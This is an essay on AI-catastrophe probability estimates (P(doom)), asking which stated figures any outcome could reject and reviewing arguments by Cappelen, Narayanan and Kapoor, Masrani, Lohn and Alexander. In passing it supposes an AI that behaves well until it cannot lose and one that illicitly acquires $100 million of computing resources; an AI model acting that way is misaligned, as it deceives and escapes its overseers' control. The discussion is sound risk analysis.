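Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so P(doom) is the product of their probabilities of failure, each assuming the earlier ways have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this for several imaginary people. The table splits their results into the first two steps, which decide whether extremely powerful AI ever exists, and the last two.

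| Imaginary person | Extremely powerful AI appears | It then destroys humanity | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

People can test the first column, which concerns whether extremely powerful AI appears, before any catastrophe happens. If such AI appeared, a rule at the 5% level would reject the strong optimist's figure for that step and nobody else's. Given his other numbers, he should then raise P(doom) from 0.01% to 1%, but he would have less reason to trust those numbers. If it failed to appear, no rule could reject the pessimist's figure, because Cappelen and colleagues set no date and have in mind a period of a few thousand years. People might also argue at length about whether a given system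 was "extremely powerful", which the paper defines as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival.

Nobody can test the second column in the same way, because the outcome that would count against a low figure is the catastrophe itself. That column has to rest on evidence from weaker systems and on the assumption that stronger ones will behave similarly.

A chain of premises covers only one route to catastrophe, so multiplying them gives too low a probability if there are other routes. The product from a list of survival stories is too high if the list omits any ways of surviving. For example, a fifth way with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, but see no reason why a longer one would prove the strong optimist right.

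Their paper also contains small mistakes of the third kind that Ord and colleagues describe, although they were multiplying only four numbers. Someone who gives each way of surviving between a 5% and a 25% chance should have a P(doom) between 32% and 81%, but the paper gives the lower figure as 24%. It also says that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. In fact, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Neither mistake affects their conclusion that the danger is at least 5%.

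### Must rivals agree on a precursor first?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 forum post, argues more generally against precise figures for AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same under every reasonable scientific framework, given the evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical even if no such asteroid has ever hit us, because everybody accepts the same mechanics and routine observations bear directly on the answer. The probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical, because people disagree about the mechanism.

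The post gives two reasons why evidence won't settle the matter. First, another year of AI development without a catastrophe is almost equally probable under a theory that predicts eventual disaster and one that doesn't, so it barely changes anyone's estimate. Second, people may react to the same event in opposite ways. If a new model finds a great many unknown security holes in software, someone who thinks AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it will raise her probability of catastrophe, while someone who thinks the discovery will frighten governments into regulating in time will lower his. The post claims only that the evidence leaves a wide range of probabilities open, not that any number is as good as any other.

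The first reason depends on the assumption that the rival theories predict the same things until the end. The post does not show that real theories of AI do this, and some don't. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about near-term AI progress as well as extinction. But their record so far doesn't favour either side on long-term risk, which gives the argument some support. The theories may differ about how fast AI improves but agree about everything else we can observe now.

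The post proposes that rivals agree in advance on a precursor and on whether it should raise or lower their probabilities. Its example is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million of computing resources without human help. If both sides accept beforehand that this would make catastrophe more likely, neither can later claim that it made us safer by serving as a warning. The two sides also need to disagree about how probable the precursor is.

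It might be hard to find a precursor that the most worried people would accept. Someone may believe that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until it could not lose, with no theft of computing resources or other visible sign beforehand. Ten years without such signs would then give her no reason to lower her probability of catastrophe. A rule can't use earlier events to test her figure unless she names one that her theory makes probable and other theories don't.

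## Which stated probabilities of AI catastrophe a rule can reject

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Most people don't specify an event, a deadline and a number, as he did, but others changed his deadline when they repeated the claim. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it as "this decade", although the article itself gets it right. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), which criticizes such figures, gives it as 2030.

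If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. Readers who saw the 2030 deadline could therefore conclude that Hubinger put the risk for each of the next few years at more than twice what he had said.

### Fourteen figures

The table lists fourteen stated probabilities, the most recent first. Two people give their own: the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Alexander's 2024 essay also includes a figure from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports what Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC, and describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

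The figures for Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen come from Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes the survey of AI researchers. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) cites a study that compared a "concerned" group with a group of "skeptics". The last two rows are medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

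| Who | Figure | Stated or reported | Catastrophe | Deadline, as reported | Outcome that would reject it at the 5% level, and who could record it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's AI forecasters | below 0.5% | October 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | the catastrophe; survivors |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | below 5% | October 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | the catastrophe; survivors |
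| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | October 2026 | "doom" | none | no outcome |
| Hubinger | above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | no outcome |
| "Concerned" group | 25% | May 2026 | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | no outcome |
| "Skeptics" | 0.1% | May 2026 | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | extinction; nobody |
| Shapira | 50% | 2026 | "AI doom" | none | no outcome |
| Yudkowsky | 95–100% | 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | none | no outcome without a deadline |
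| Andreessen | 0% | 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | none | extinction; nobody |
| Median AI researcher | 10% | December 2024 | extinction or extreme disempowerment | none | no outcome |
| Alexander | 20% | 2024 | AI destroys all humans | 2100 | no outcome |
| Bengio | 20% | 2024 | global catastrophe | none | no outcome |
| Tournament's AI experts | 3% | 2022 | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | extinction; nobody |
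| Tournament's superforecasters | 0.38% | 2022 | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | extinction; nobody |

Six of the figures have no deadline, though some speakers may have given one that a later report left out. Seven are between 5% and 95%, where no outcome is grounds for rejecting a claim. Four have both problems, so nine have at least one.

A rule could reject six of the fourteen probabilities, but only if the catastrophe happened. Four of the six are probabilities of extinction, which would leave no one to reject them. The other two, both from AIRO, are for catastrophes that would leave survivors. AIRO also forecasts smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and the outcomes of many of those forecasts will be known long before 2050.

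At the 1% level, the rule would no longer reject the tournament experts' 3%, or AIRO's figure of below 5% by 2050, even if the catastrophes occurred.

Cosmos Institute concludes in an essay that a P(doom) of 30% carries no information about the world, because no single outcome would show it was wrong. The essay also dismisses Andreessen's 0% as a logical impossibility, on the grounds that nobody can rule out something whose conditions have never been tested. By the essay's own standard, however, 0% is the best figure in the table, even if it may be rash to believe, because it is the only one that an observation could prove wrong.

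Whether a rule can reject a bound on the probability of a catastrophe depends on the bound's direction. "Below 0.5%" fails if the catastrophe happens, because every probability in that range makes the catastrophe very unlikely. "Above 10%" can't fail, because the range includes both 11%, at which the catastrophe probably won't happen, and 99%, at which it probably will.

A modest revision can also prevent the rule from rejecting a stated probability. One of Shapira's guests had published a P(doom) of 3.38% in June 2025 and raised it to 8% during their conversation. If a catastrophe occurred, the rule would reject 3.38% but not 8%.

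### If anyone builds it

None of the fourteen figures comes with a condition such as "if we build it". Yudkowsky does make a conditional claim in the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligent AI trained by methods like today's. If somebody builds such a system and people are still alive many years later, the claim is false. It is therefore easier to reject than most of the figures in the table, as long as both sides agree on what counts as superintelligence and how long to wait.

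Until somebody builds superintelligent AI, our survival is no evidence for or against the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that today's models would be easy to make friendly, and later maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. A reader on the forum where the essay also appeared replied that there are good reasons to expect dangerous behaviour only from very capable systems. If so, weaker systems can't test the theory. The lack of a test is a reason to have less confidence in a probability near 100%, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

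A P(doom) also depends on a second condition that people usually leave out, which is what everyone else will do about the danger. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity if governments don't regulate it and almost no chance if they do. If she is 90% sure they will regulate it, her P(doom) is 2%. A catastrophe would be grounds to reject the 2%, although she might have been wrong about governments and not about AI.

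A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) pointed out that asteroids don't raise this problem. We can calculate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no comparable baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

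### No reference class and no tested theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in that essay that governments should not base policy on any such figure. They consider how a forecaster might justify one to a sceptic.

A forecaster might count similar cases, as car insurers do. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

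She might instead deduce the figure from a theory. Sherlock Holmes can say he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Astronomers can deduce the probability of an asteroid impact in a similar way, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Some people have tried to estimate when human-level AI will arrive from the amount of computation the brain performs, but this does not give a probability of losing control of it.

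The remaining possibility is a personal probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a feeling dressed up as a number. They point out that these probabilities differ widely even after months of discussion. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on a graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is separate from the problem of rejection. One in six is an excellent estimate of the chance that a die will show five, backed by a vast reference class, but no single throw could justify rejecting it. Extinction would justify rejecting the superforecasters' 0.38%, which has no such support. The objection is more useful than rejection because it applies before the event and to both high and low figures.

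They also argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust. Suppose F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. G does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that F would get the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that we can't detect a forecaster who systematically overstates small risks.

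This seems too pessimistic, because the calculation has F and G answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough for the logarithmic score, because the two differ only on events with a probability below 1%. Testing only a forecaster's low probabilities requires even fewer. If she says 1% for events that really have a chance of one in a million, a rule at the 5% level will reject her after 299 independent events if none of them has happened, which is almost certain. But it is hard to find 299 events that resemble the destruction of humanity by AI, so the argument about track records depends on the argument about reference classes and adds little to it.

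Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. One of their reasons fails for extinction. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster will report the top of her range to be safe. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to score her forecast. Their other reasons are more convincing. People who believe that AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause.

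Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they think forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects can help governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Narayanan mentions that he advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. But he and Kapoor say that the latest estimates of existential risk are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

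### Is "negligible" any better?

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and to choose policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". They don't say that it is negligible, but they do indicate roughly what probability they would call optimistic. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

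A claim that the risk is negligible would face the same objections. Past technologies are no better a reference class than extinct animals, no tested theory implies a figure below 0.015%, and nobody has a record of predicting such catastrophes. Only extinction could reject a claim that has a number and a deadline, and it isn't clear that anything could reject one that has neither.

Their essay also makes a probability claim, though without a number, when it says that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. Another commenter asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions too. If the forecasts are unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

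Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer, in a note, is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions. This is a reasonable political principle. But people who think the burden belongs to whoever exposes others to danger will instead scrutinize low estimates used to argue against restrictions, and neither principle is evidence about the size of the risk.

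### Masrani and Chugg: argue, and leave out the number

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, researchers in machine learning and statistics, have a more basic objection, which draws on Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. They refused to give a P(doom) when they debated Shapira in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Chugg said that any number he gave would vary wildly from day to day. He also thinks the numbers add nothing to a debate. If one analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 50, they will start arguing about weapons and incentives, which they could have done without the numbers.

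Shapira's guest raised his figure from 3.38% to 8% in one conversation, in response to arguments. Because he gave numbers, listeners could tell how much the arguments had changed his view. They couldn't have told that if he had only said "I'm somewhat more worried now." His change therefore supports Chugg's first point less than it seems to.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* starts from the expert community's view that there is about a one in two chance that AI agents will be able to outperform people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. An audience member then claims to be a greater expert and shouts that the chance is over a thousand times greater than one half. Masrani thinks all three are making the same invalid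 argument, because people can defend any number by appealing to expertise.

They can't defend just any number. Coherence excludes the shouted figure, which would be more than 500 and so isn't a probability. Coherence doesn't exclude 0.00001%, though, and Masrani is right that we can't choose between 0.00001% and one half from the figures alone. Ord's figure has the advantage of summarising what many researchers think, and we can check those researchers' forecasts of nearer events.

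Masrani would accept a probability only if real or simulated data constrained it. That is too strict as a general rule, because some superforecasters are well calibrated even though they give probabilities for wars and elections without a dataset. He replies that they succeed because they keep correcting their errors, and that only a select few can do this. That may be why they succeed, but it implies that a probability without a dataset can be informative when forecasters can correct it against later events. Nobody can correct a probability of extinction this way, so Masrani's objection applies there, for much the same reason as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

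Popper himself, who came to accept probabilities for single events, would not have gone as far.

Masrani also has to explain how people should make decisions without probabilities. Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. If the president alerts the army but not the banana plantations, Alexander says, he must think that the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani answers that the president and his advisers would propose actions, criticise them, and carry out the one that best survived criticism. They would reject alerting the plantations at once, because it would accomplish nothing.

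But this criticism of the banana plan depends on the judgment that aliens probably don't want bananas. Masrani is right that this judgment doesn't need a number, but other decisions are harder to make without one. Suppose a government has a fixed budget for preventing disasters, and the proposals to spend more on AI and to spend more on pandemics both survive criticism. Masrani advises continuing to criticize them until only one is left. If the budget is due before then, somebody has to judge which disaster is more likely, and by roughly how much.

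Masrani's own views on AI show what is lost when people don't state probabilities. In his written exchange, he says that he first decided to do nothing about the risk, that Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully criticised that decision, and that devoting time and resources to the problem is now the most defensible choice. In the debate with Shapira, he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. These opinions seem very different, but without numbers we can't tell how different.

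He does accept scales, such as a rating from 1 to 10 for how strongly someone believes something. He objects to calling the rating a probability, because people will then compare a guess about AI with a figure for volcanoes that comes from counting eruptions. His warning is fair, but anyone dividing money between the two dangers has to make that comparison, whatever the rating is called.

### Belief and Plausibility

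Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep stated probabilities but ask for more numbers, because he thinks a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. In the case of AI, he thinks ignorance dominates.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The star you have seen supports a figure of 1/6 for rolling a star, which Lohn calls your *Belief*. The two blank sides are ruled out, so a star is possible on the other four, and its *Plausibility* is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Lohn writes the evidence as three numbers that add up to one, for certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is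 C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N).

Two people who give very different probabilities may therefore agree about part of the evidence. The concerned group's 25% is 250 times the skeptics' 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have a Belief of 0.05%:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | about 50% |
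| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | about 99.9% |

In that case they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so Lohn's example shows only what is possible. Given the reasons the groups offered, he thinks their Beliefs probably did differ.

Lohn's method makes claims harder to reject. We can treat Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest probabilities that a person's evidence allows, although Lohn warns that this reading can fail when experts conflict. If an extinction left somebody to apply a rule, that person would reject the skeptics' 0.1% but not the first row of the table, which allows probabilities up to about 50%. The more ignorance people admit, the fewer outcomes can count against their claims. Total ignorance may be an honest description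 of what we know about AI, but no outcome could count against it.

The result of combining experts' estimates also depends on the convention used. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they don't commit the rest to either outcome, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard formula gives 4.2% for both, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. A catastrophe would reject the 4.2% at the 5% level, but it would not reject either expert's own figure. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming. He also admits that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and says his main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

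Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to show how much the person stating it knows. He would give 50% to heads on a fair coin, to heads on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and to one of two outcomes of a process he knows nothing about. In his view, the 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know what it is based on can ask.

Lohn is right that the three cases are the same for one toss, and a rule treats them the same. But if the first toss is heads, the probability of heads on the second stays at 50% for the fair coin and rises above 50% for the suspect coin. We can therefore find out how ignorant a forecaster is by asking what would change her probability and by how much, as in conditional trees. The answers give Lohn much of what he wants and are easier to check than a figure for ignorance.

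### Probabilities as guides to decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and ask only why a government should act on estimates of P(doom). Defenders of P(doom) nevertheless often say that critics like them have misunderstood what a probability is. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses their essay of a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology.

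Alexander offers a fuller defence. He first argues that "unlikely" covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of people landing on Mars by 2050, which a space agency might want to treat differently. This is a good reason to state a number, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe it.

He then asks what makes some numbers better than others. When Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, says that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, he thinks the figure has several valuable properties:

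- things to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time;
- other good forecasters would independently arrive at something similar;
- it rises and falls sensibly with the news;
- an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who used a random number.

He says that if someone refuses to call this a probability, we can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He gives his own shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

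The 20% doesn't have the properties that made the 17% valuable. Nobody can check how often such events happen when forecasters give them 20%. Other good forecasters have not reached a similar figure, since the superforecasters' median was more than fifty times lower. Nobody can compare the profits of people who relied on different figures for extinction. The 20% may still change sensibly in response to news, but the tournament gives little reason to be confident of that. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but says a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion, which defends the 20% as a report of what he thinks.

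He also defends quoting Bengio's 20%, comparing it to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Such a statement points to the arguments that convinced the experts but is not itself an argument. The comparison is fair if the listener then looks at those arguments. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries that most people won't, because they hear "10%" from a specialist and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

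No rejection rule applies to a personal probability that only guides its owner's decisions, and none is needed. Cosmos Institute thinks this lets people treat the same number as both a rough heuristic and a serious input to policy. In its view, people should stop using the number in expected value calculations if it is a heuristic, and the number has to meet a higher standard if it is an input to policy.

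A rough number can be good enough for a calculation, though, if every figure in the plausible range leads to the same decision. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that a government values at $10 trillion. It is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%. The superforecasters, at 0.38%, and Shapira, at 50%, should both buy it without first settling their disagreement, but the skeptics, at 0.1%, should not. A commenter on Hanania's article also thought that two different probabilities, 2% and 17%, call for much the same policy.

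If the precaution costs $1 trillion, it is worth buying only when the probability is above 20%. Hinton's 10% and the concerned group's 25% then lead to opposite decisions, and no outcome would let a rule reject either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly worried about costly measures like this, such as restricting AI development. Their objection is strong against such measures but much weaker against the cheap precaution, which a government could justify without knowing whether the probability is 1% or 50%.
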